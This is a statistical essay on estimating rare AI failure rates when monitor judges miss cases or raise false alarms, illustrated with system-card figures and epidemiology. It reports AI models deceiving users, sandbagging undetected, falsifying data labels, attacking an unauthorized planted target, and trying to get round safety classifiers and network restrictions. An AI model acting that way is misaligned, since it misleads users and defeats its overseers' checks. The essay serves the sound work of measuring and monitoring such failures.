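The monitor for o1 was a GPT-4o model that read each answer together with the reasoning behind it. Its 92% accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that were right, which combines sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The monitor raised 180 flags in the main set, so even if all of them were false, its false-positive rate there was at most about 0.18%. Wrongly flagging 8% of the honest answers would have produced about 8,200 flags.

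The errors in the validation set were therefore either misses or false alarms on honest answers that were much harder to recognize as honest than ordinary ones. If the monitor's false alarm rate was also only 0.18% on this set, nearly all the errors were misses. An accuracy of 92% would then mean a sensitivity of 84% if half of the validation set was deceptive, 61% if a fifth was, and 22% if a tenth was. OpenAI does not give the share, so readers cannot tell from the accuracy figure how much deception the monitor missed.

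The estimated rate depends as much on the definition of deception as on the monitor's accuracy. OpenAI sorted the 180 flags by the reasons the monitor gave. In 91 cases, the model withheld information because of a policy it had imagined. OpenAI prints one example of this and does not consider it "deception per se". In 46 cases, the behavior was relatively harmless. The remaining 43 were mostly references that the model knew it was inventing, as its reasoning showed. Counting only those 43 gives a rate of 0.04%, about a quarter of the headline figure.

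Having experts sort the flagged answers tests the monitor's precision but cannot reveal the cases it missed. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed fewer cases than it flagged, the experts would have had to read about 1,700 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find no deception.

### A corrected rate for GPT-5

OpenAI published more about its monitor for GPT-5. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 system, and about 4.8% of those from its predecessor, o3. On the validation set it had a precision of 81% and a recall, or sensitivity, of 84%. The simplest correction takes both figures at face value:

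θ = 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%

The same calculation gives 4.6% for o3. The correction is small because false alarms and misses almost cancel out. But the precision measured on the validation set applies to real traffic only if deception was equally common in both. OpenAI describes the set as "deceptive and non-deceptive conversations", which suggests that it collected examples of each.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs the false-positive rate instead. If a share π of the validation set was deceptive, the published precision and sensitivity imply

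α = 0.84 × (0.19 / 0.81) × π / (1 − π)

The table shows the results for several values of π, assuming that the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same in real traffic.

| Deceptive share of validation set, π | Implied false-positive rate | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking | Corrected rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
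| 20% | 4.9% | −3.6% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 19.7% | −27% | −23% |

If half the validation set was deceptive, the monitor flagged about a fifth of the honest responses in it. Yet it flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking responses. So either less than about a tenth of the validation set was deceptive, or its honest conversations were more likely to be wrongly flagged than ordinary ones. In the second case, the validation set's false-positive rate does not apply to gpt-5-thinking's responses, and the rate that does apply can't be calculated from the published figures. If the monitor's 84% sensitivity does apply, the true rate of deception in gpt-5-thinking's responses could be from zero to 2.5%.

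A confidence interval also requires the number of conversations in the validation set. The smallest counts that match both published percentages are 25 deceptive conversations, of which the monitor caught 21, and 5 false alarms. If these counts came from a random sample of the same traffic, the 95% interval would be about 1.6% to 2.5%. If they came from a set of 500 conversations, 5% of them deceptive, it would be about 0.1% to 2.4%. A larger set would narrow both intervals. No one outside OpenAI can calculate the real interval, because the size of the validation set and its share of deceptive conversations are missing.

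False positives can also make progress look smaller than it is. In the raw figures, o3 deceived users 2.3 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. With a false-positive rate of 1% for both models, the corrected ratio is 3.5.

### Using one judge to compare models

The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra also compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

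Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The 95% interval for Astra's flag rate is about 0.04% to 0.09%. It accounts for sampling error but not for the monitor's errors, so it is not an interval for the failure rate.

The comparison is fair only if the monitor is equally good at catching both models' failures. OpenAI gives a reason to doubt this in the same system card: the monitor relies on a model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe failures but only 42% of Astra's, the two models could have failed equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding work, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but even a smaller drop would exaggerate the improvement.

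Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, a better monitor would not correct for that. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model voiced that suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made from simulated conversations with what happened after release, but they used the same graders for both. The comparison therefore tests the simulation more than the graders, whose errors can affect the forecast and the production measurement equally. For example, before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in production, 1.4 times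 as many. If the grader had caught every violation but also wrongly flagged 20 in every 100,000 harmless outputs, the corrected forecast would be about 27 and the true production rate about 43, or 1.6 times as many, so the shared false alarms would have made the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Judges sometimes flag harmless responses as failures. OpenAI investigated a suspicious safety score in its GPT-5.5 system card and traced it to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow these translations. An investigation like this partly checks the judge's precision, but harmless responses that raise the failure rate only slightly may never prompt one.

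### Counting users in crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 figures describe users rather than model failures, but they involve the same estimation problem. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI said these initial estimates might change materially. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

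A false-positive rate of 0.01% would be enough to produce the reported figure of 0.01% of messages, even if no message showed signs of psychosis or mania. False positives can distort the share of users even more. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and a typical user sends 100 messages a week, a false-positive rate of only 0.001% per message would wrongly count about 0.1% of users, more than the reported 0.07%.

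OpenAI's announcement gives no sensitivity, precision or false-positive rate for these classifiers, so nobody can use it to correct the figures. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists judged how well the model had responded in over 1,800 responses. Those judgments do not show whether the classifiers were right about the users.

Those expert labels were not fully reliable, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had a related problem with its factuality grader for GPT-5, which agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. Staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the humans did.

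Internal validation on a random sample, which Stamatis and colleagues used for the Ash chatbot, would be harder for OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05% of messages, 600 random messages would contain 0.3 positives on average, compared with 6 in the Ash sample. OpenAI would need to use a far larger sample or choose messages by the classifier's score.

### None seen, none flagged, and below a limit

A report of zero failures can mean three things. "No failures seen" means that a reliable reviewer examined every transcript and found none. "No failures flagged" means that a judge whose sensitivity is uncertain found none. "A failure rate below x" is a statistical claim that needs a sample size, a confidence level and, if a judge did the labelling, the judge's sensitivity.

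Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is Schoen and colleagues' 2025 study of anti-scheming training, which found no deliberate misgrading in 2,800 runs of a specially trained o4-mini. If the runs were independent and the check on each was reliable, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.11%. With a judge that caught only 20% of cases, the limit would be 0.54%.

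The zeros for GPT-6 Astra come from tests of whether it would overstep its task. In one, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI reported Astra's result as "0% of cases" in its launch announcement, and added in the system card that a zero here does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

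The system card also allows a rough upper limit on the attack rate. OpenAI writes that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs of this test. Even one attempt would round to more than 0.2% if there were fewer than 400 runs, so there must have been at least 400. Zero attacks in 400 independent runs would put the attack rate below 0.75%. However, the runs were probably not independent, because they came from a selected group of difficult problems, and the count would miss any attack that the grader failed to recognise.

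A limit on a failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17% with a 95% interval of about 0.10% to 0.27%. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.015%, at least a sixfold reduction. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned being evaluated.

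OpenAI's coding simulation produced no flags at level 4, which is for misbehaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0055% on the flag rate, but the upper limit on the failure rate is that figure divided by the monitor's sensitivity. OpenAI reports that level 4 flags have only appeared as false positives or in synthetic tests of the monitor, so the monitor's sensitivity to natural failures of this kind is unknown.

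In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to gain improper access to a service. Together, these made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure isn't an upper limit on the failure rate, because it counts only the attempts that the monitoring caught. If the monitoring caught only one case in five, as the judge in *Catching One in Five* did, the true rate could be as high as 0.05%.

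Anthropic also reports that monitoring surfaced no instances of sandbagging. This is especially weak evidence that none occurred, because a model that deliberately performs badly can look like one that lacks the ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch it. Anthropic's monitoring of a different model may work better, but finding no instances can't set an upper limit on the sandbagging rate without a measurement of how often the monitoring catches sandbagging.

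Williams and colleagues did state an explicit limit, predicting that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than 0.00286% of GPT-5.4's responses. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in their sample of roughly 700,000 responses, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%.

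The calculation assumes that their automated audit finds every new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. Their evidence is one retrospective test, in which the audit found calculator hacking, a behaviour they describe as relatively prevalent. If the audit detected only behaviours that occurred at least 100 times, the limit would rise to about 0.018%, more than six times the published figure.

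## The designs compared at a fixed labelling budget

Suppose the evaluator in the running example can pay for 490 gold labels, enough for all 290 flagged transcripts and 200 others. The table compares five designs. The *relative standard error* is the standard error divided by the true failure rate of 0.1%, so at 100% a typical error is as large as the rate.

| Design | Use of the budget | Relative standard error | What must carry over from outside |
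|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 490 random transcripts from the main set | 143% | Nothing |
| Two-phase sampling | All 290 flagged transcripts and 200 random unflagged ones | 100% | Nothing |
| Combined | All 290 flagged transcripts and 200 external failures | 16% | Sensitivity |
| External gold labels | 200 external failures and 290 external non-failures | 520% | Sensitivity and false-positive rate |
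| External repeated measures | Repeated verdicts, no gold labels | None without further assumptions | Error rates and the relation between errors |

These figures assume that transcripts are independent and that the external error rates apply to the main set.

### Labels from the main set alone

In two-phase sampling, experts confirm 40 failures among the flagged transcripts, and each labelled unflagged transcript represents about 249 unflagged transcripts. About 96% of the time, the 200 labelled unflagged transcripts include none of the 10 missed failures, and the evaluator reports 40 failures. About 4% of the time they include one, and the evaluator reports about 290. The average over many repetitions is the correct 50, but no result falls between 40 and about 290.

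Mean square error is a poor summary of this pattern because it mostly reflects the rare large overestimates. The 96% of results that are off by only 10 failures contribute about 4% of it. A relative standard error of 100% corresponds to an error of 50 failures, but no result is off by that amount. Mean square error would also favour an evaluator who reported only the confirmed failures and never checked the unflagged transcripts for failures the judge missed. That evaluator's relative root mean square error would be 24%.

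Two-phase sampling gives a weaker upper bound than a random audit, as it does with larger budgets. If the 200 sampled unflagged transcripts contain no failures, the rule of three allows about 750 missed failures, so θ could be as high as 1.6%. A random audit that finds no failures gives an upper bound of 0.6%.

Two-phase sampling would be more precise with Neyman allocation, which assigns about 61 labels to flagged transcripts and 429 to unflagged ones and lowers the relative standard error to 73%. Choi and colleagues found a similar effect when they audited GPT-5.5's answers in groups defined by the model's confidence. With 200 labels, their root mean square error was 4.6 percentage points when they gave every group the same number of labels and 2.5 when they allocated labels in proportion to group size. But in the running example, even the best split leaves a standard error more than four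 times that of the combined design.

### Internal precision and external sensitivity

The combined design starts from the formula for precision, sθ/q, which rearranges to

sθ = q × precision

Dividing by s gives the combined estimator:

θ = q × precision / s

In the running example, this gives 0.0058 × (40/290) / 0.8 = 0.001, which is the true rate. The formula does not include the false-positive rate because experts have read every flagged transcript and removed the false alarms.

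Each input comes from a sample suited to measuring it. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains that how researchers draw a validation sample determines which accuracy measures it can provide. Selecting transcripts by the judge's verdict gives a valid estimate of precision, and selecting known failures gives a valid estimate of sensitivity. A random sample gives both, but here it contains too few failures.

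The relative variance has two parts:

relative variance ≈ 1/(confirmed failures) + (1 − s)/(s × external failures)

With 40 confirmed and 200 external failures, the squared relative standard error is 0.025 + 0.00125, so the relative standard error is 16%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 40, which would vary if the evaluator ran the model again. If the evaluator cares only about these 50,000 transcripts, the relative standard error is about 8%.

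When a judge raises too many flags for experts to read them all, the evaluator can review a random fraction f. Kegler (2005), in *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition*, worked out the variance for this case while studying brain injuries in hospital records. If T is the expected number of true cases among the flagged records, the estimated number has a variance of about

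T × [precision + (1 − precision)/f]

Reviewing half of the 290 flags would free 145 labels but raise the relative standard error of the combined estimate from 16% to 22%. Kegler showed that if researchers ignore the extra variance from partial review, their confidence intervals are too narrow. With a precision of 70% and a tenth of the cases reviewed, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 68% to 73% of the time. Using the corrected variance raised this to between 92% and 95%.

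### Precedents in epidemiology

The combined estimator already exists in epidemiology. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* (Bollaerts, Rekkas and colleagues, 2020) derives it, along with other ways to obtain true prevalence from observed prevalence and two measures of accuracy. The paper suggests estimating sensitivity from a sample of people with the disease and precision from a separate sample of people whom the database flags, which is especially useful for rare diseases.

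Bollaerts and colleagues apply the formula to a condition rarer than the failures in the running example. Diagnostic codes flagged 185 of 417,997 children in Ottawa as having intussusception, a bowel obstruction. With a precision of 72.4% and a sensitivity of 89.3%, the formula gives 185 × 0.724 / 0.893 = 150 cases, or 0.036%, which matches the count from the original study. That study supplied all the inputs, so the match confirms the algebra but does not test whether a sensitivity from elsewhere would have worked. Bollaerts and colleagues also varied each input by one standard error and found that combining precision with sensitivity gave the smallest errors in the scenarios they tried, which had prevalences of 1% and above.

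American estimates of influenza use test sensitivities from outside sources. In *Estimating Influenza Disease Burden from Population-Based Surveillance Data in the United States*, Reed, Chaves and colleagues (2015) divided the number of laboratory-confirmed hospital cases by the share of patients with respiratory infections whom hospitals tested, and by the sensitivity of the tests. They measured the share tested in patient records and took the sensitivity from published studies. For rapid tests, for example, they used 60% for patients under 65 and 40% for older ones.

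Their results also show that applying one correction to every site can cause large errors. For patients aged 65 and over in 2010–11, the pooled data implied 5.2 true hospitalisations for each reported one, but the figure for individual sites ranged from 2.2 to 11.6. Hospitals tested different shares of their patients and used different tests. The pooled figure would have given 2.4 times the site's own estimate at the lowest site and less than half the site's own estimate at the highest.

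*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* estimated missed cases differently, with capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between data sources to estimate how many cases all of them missed. The researchers first removed 41,062 whooping cough episodes that appeared only in billing codes, because only about 9% of such episodes were real. An evaluator could apply capture–recapture to several judges, but simple versions of the method assume that the sources miss cases independently, and language-model judges often do not.

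### How much transport error each design can bear

If the judge catches 40% of natural failures but 80% of external ones, experts will confirm about 20 failures in the main set. The combined estimate will be 20/0.8 = 25 failures, half the true number.

In the next table, the external sensitivity stays at 80% and the natural sensitivity varies. The last two columns show how many labels from the main set the other designs would need to match the combined design's root mean square error.

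| Natural sensitivity | Average combined estimate | Relative root mean square error | Labels for a random audit to match | Labels for two-phase sampling to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.12% | 26% | 15,000 | 1,300 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 16% | 38,000 | 19,700 |
| 60% | 0.075% | 29% | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 40% | 0.05% | 51% | 3,800 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 0.025% | 75% | 1,800 | 1,700 |

With 490 labels, the combined design has the lowest mean square error even if the judge catches only a fifth of natural failures. This is partly because an estimate that is too low can hardly be off by more than 100%, so mean square error also favours an evaluator who always answers "zero". A safety team should set its own minimum for the share of natural failures the judge catches. If the team can tolerate an underestimate of at most a quarter, that minimum is 60% here.

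Designs that rely on fewer assumptions do better as the labelling budget grows. Shen and colleagues derive this trade-off for maximum likelihood with assumed error rates. Assuming the error rates lowers the variance, but this advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows, while the bias from a wrong assumption remains. The method without the assumption therefore eventually becomes more accurate. In the running example with a natural sensitivity of 40%, this happens at about 2,600 labels.

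The design that uses only external gold labels can tolerate much less error in the judge's false-positive rate. Its relative standard error of 520% is already far too high. If an existing dataset were large enough to make sampling error in the judge's error rates negligible, the relative standard error would fall to 43%, all of it from estimating the flagged share. Even then, an error of 0.11 percentage points in the false-positive rate, such as 0.39% instead of 0.5%, would make this design less accurate than a random audit of 490 transcripts, and an error of 0.07 points would make it less accurate than two-phase sampling.

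The internal labels are unlikely to reveal a transport error. A random sample of 200 unflagged transcripts has a 4% chance of including a missed failure if the judge misses 10 failures, and an 11% chance if it misses 30. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) studies how to merge an unbiased estimate with one whose bias is unknown. Merging could help little here because the difference between the two-phase and combined estimates is too noisy to reveal even a 50% bias.

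### The cost of external failures

The 490 labels do not include the work of finding 200 external failures. If experts found them by reading random transcripts from a set with a failure rate of 10%, they would read about 2,000. With the same total number of labels, two-phase sampling would have a relative standard error of 34%, twice that of the combined design. If the external failure rate were 1%, experts would have to read about 20,000 transcripts, and two-phase sampling with that many labels would match the combined design's 16% without assuming transportability. The combined design is worthwhile only if each external failure takes fewer than about 97 gold labels to find.

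Staging failures or using an existing collection requires much less labelling. Kegler notes that finding the missed cases of an uncommon condition may take a very large sample of general records unless some other marker narrows the search. For an evaluator, user reports could be that marker.

The evaluator also needs far fewer than 200 external failures. With 40, the relative standard error rises only from 16% to 18%, and with 20 it rises to 19%, because the count of confirmed failures in the main set is still the main source of uncertainty. Forty natural failures are therefore often better than 200 staged ones. For example, if the judge catches 80% of staged failures but less than about 70% of natural ones, the natural set gives a more accurate estimate.

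### Common and extremely rare failures

The following table repeats the comparison for other failure rates, with the same 50,000 transcripts, 80% sensitivity, 0.5% false-positive rate and 490 labels. When the judge flags more than 290 transcripts, experts review a random 290 of them. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it flags only 254, and the 36 spare labels go to unflagged transcripts or external failures. The middle columns show relative standard errors if the external error rates carry over. The last column shows how low the natural sensitivity can fall, while the external sensitivity stays at 80%, before another design has a lower mean square error.

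| True θ | Flags | Random audit | Two-phase | Combined | External gold labels | Natural sensitivity at which the combined design loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,225 | 14% | 10% | 4% | 6% | 71%, to two-phase sampling |
| 1% | 648 | 45% | 32% | 7% | 52% | 44%, to a random audit |
| 0.1% | 290 | 143% | 100% | 16% | 520% | Never |
| 0.01% | 254 | 450% | 290% | 50% | 5,200% | Never |

At a failure rate of 10%, every design gives a usable estimate, so there is little reason to risk a transport error. Even external gold labels do well, but only if the judge has very few false positives. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for calibration to beat using the same labels for direct human evaluation.

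At 0.01%, the combined design still has the smallest error, but its estimate rests on about four confirmed failures. Experts read 64 flagged transcripts for each failure they confirm, compared with 7 at a rate of 0.1%. The evaluator could have the judge score more transcripts, but halving the error would take four times as many and about 1,000 expert reviews. If the evaluator can alter the model, another option is to amplify the failures. Reichherzer and colleagues found that estimates from their method, ALE, worsened only gradually as they reduced the number of labels.

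### The contribution of repeated measures

These comparisons give no standard error for external repeated measures because repeated verdicts alone do not determine the judge's error rates. An evaluator who assumes independent errors can fit a latent-class model, but its estimates are also less reliable when failures are rare. Simulations in *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of diagnostic tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, gave very unreliable estimates of prevalence and sensitivity when the disease was uncommon, samples were small and the gold standard was incomplete. Without any gold-standard observations, even larger samples could fail to recover the true values.

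Repeats can still help the evaluator decide where to use gold labels. Suppose the judge scores the unflagged transcripts again. If its errors are independent between runs, the second run flags about 8 of the 10 missed failures and raises about 249 new false alarms. Two hundred gold labels on these 257 transcripts would find about six missed failures, compared with an average of 0.04 on 200 random unflagged transcripts. If the judge gives the same verdicts both times, the second run flags nothing new. External repeats show how often the judge changes its verdict, and so whether a second run is likely to be worth the cost.

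### Conditions for choosing a design

A random audit is the best choice when the evaluator wants an upper bound that does not depend on the judge. It also suits moderately rare failures when the judge may miss most of them.

Two-phase sampling is attractive when the evaluator can collect thousands of labels or when the judge misses almost no failures. It is also safer at failure rates near 10% if the external sensitivity could be wrong by more than about a tenth. With a few hundred labels and a failure rate of 0.1%, it mainly produces a list of confirmed failures, which the combined design also provides.

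The combined design suits rare failures if experts can read most of the flags, external failures are easy to obtain, and the evaluator has evidence that the judge catches them about as often as natural ones. Because both designs start with a review of the flagged transcripts, the evaluator can decide how to allocate the other 200 labels after that review, when the number of confirmed failures shows how precise the combined estimate can be.

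External gold labels alone are suitable only if failures are common or the false-positive rate in the external data almost exactly matches the rate in the evaluation data. External repeated measures are useful for planning but cannot replace gold labels.

### Sensitivity analysis

When validation leaves an error rate uncertain, the evaluator can show how the result changes as that rate varies. *Comparison and bias analysis of medically attended acute gastroenteritis incidence estimates* does this for cases identified from diagnostic codes. The best available values, a sensitivity of 36.3% and a specificity of 97.4%, gave an estimate of 4.3 episodes per 100 person-years. With the same sensitivity, raising the specificity from 96.4% to 99.4% raised the estimate from 1.4 to 9.7. At specificities below 96%, the estimates were negative.

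The corresponding table for the running example shows the Rogan–Gladen estimate of θ before experts have reviewed any flags:

| False-positive rate | s = 95% | s = 80% | s = 60% | s = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.35% | 0.47% | 0.70% |
| 0.4% | 0.19% | 0.23% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| 0.6% | −0.02% | −0.03% | −0.03% | −0.05% |

Reviewing the 290 flags removes most of this uncertainty. Once experts find that 250 of them are false alarms, the false-positive rate in the main set must be about 0.5%, so only that row still applies. The evaluator can then report 40 confirmed failures (0.08% of transcripts) and estimate a failure rate of 0.10% if the judge catches 80% of failures, or 0.20% if it catches 40%.

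A simulation can turn such a range into a distribution. Bollaerts and colleagues draw each uncertain input at random many times, discard impossible combinations and calculate the prevalence for each remaining draw. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* also presents simulated distributions of precision and true prevalence for hepatitis C diagnoses. For the judge, a distribution based only on 200 staged failures would be too narrow, because it would reflect sampling error but not the chance that natural failures are harder to catch. If the evaluator instead treats every sensitivity from 40% to 90% as equally likely, the average estimate is 0.13%, and 95% of the draws lie between 0.09% and 0.19%. These figures do not account for noise in the count of 40.

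The evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable failure rate and calculate how sensitive the judge must be. If that rate is 0.2%, the 40 confirmed failures, a rate of 0.08%, are consistent with it only if the judge catches at least 0.08/0.2 = 40% of failures. Allowing for noise in the count at 95% confidence raises the required sensitivity to about 52%. A small set of natural failures can test whether the judge meets this requirement. If it catches 16 of 20, its sensitivity is probably above 52%, since a judge with 52% sensitivity would catch that many only about 1% of the time.
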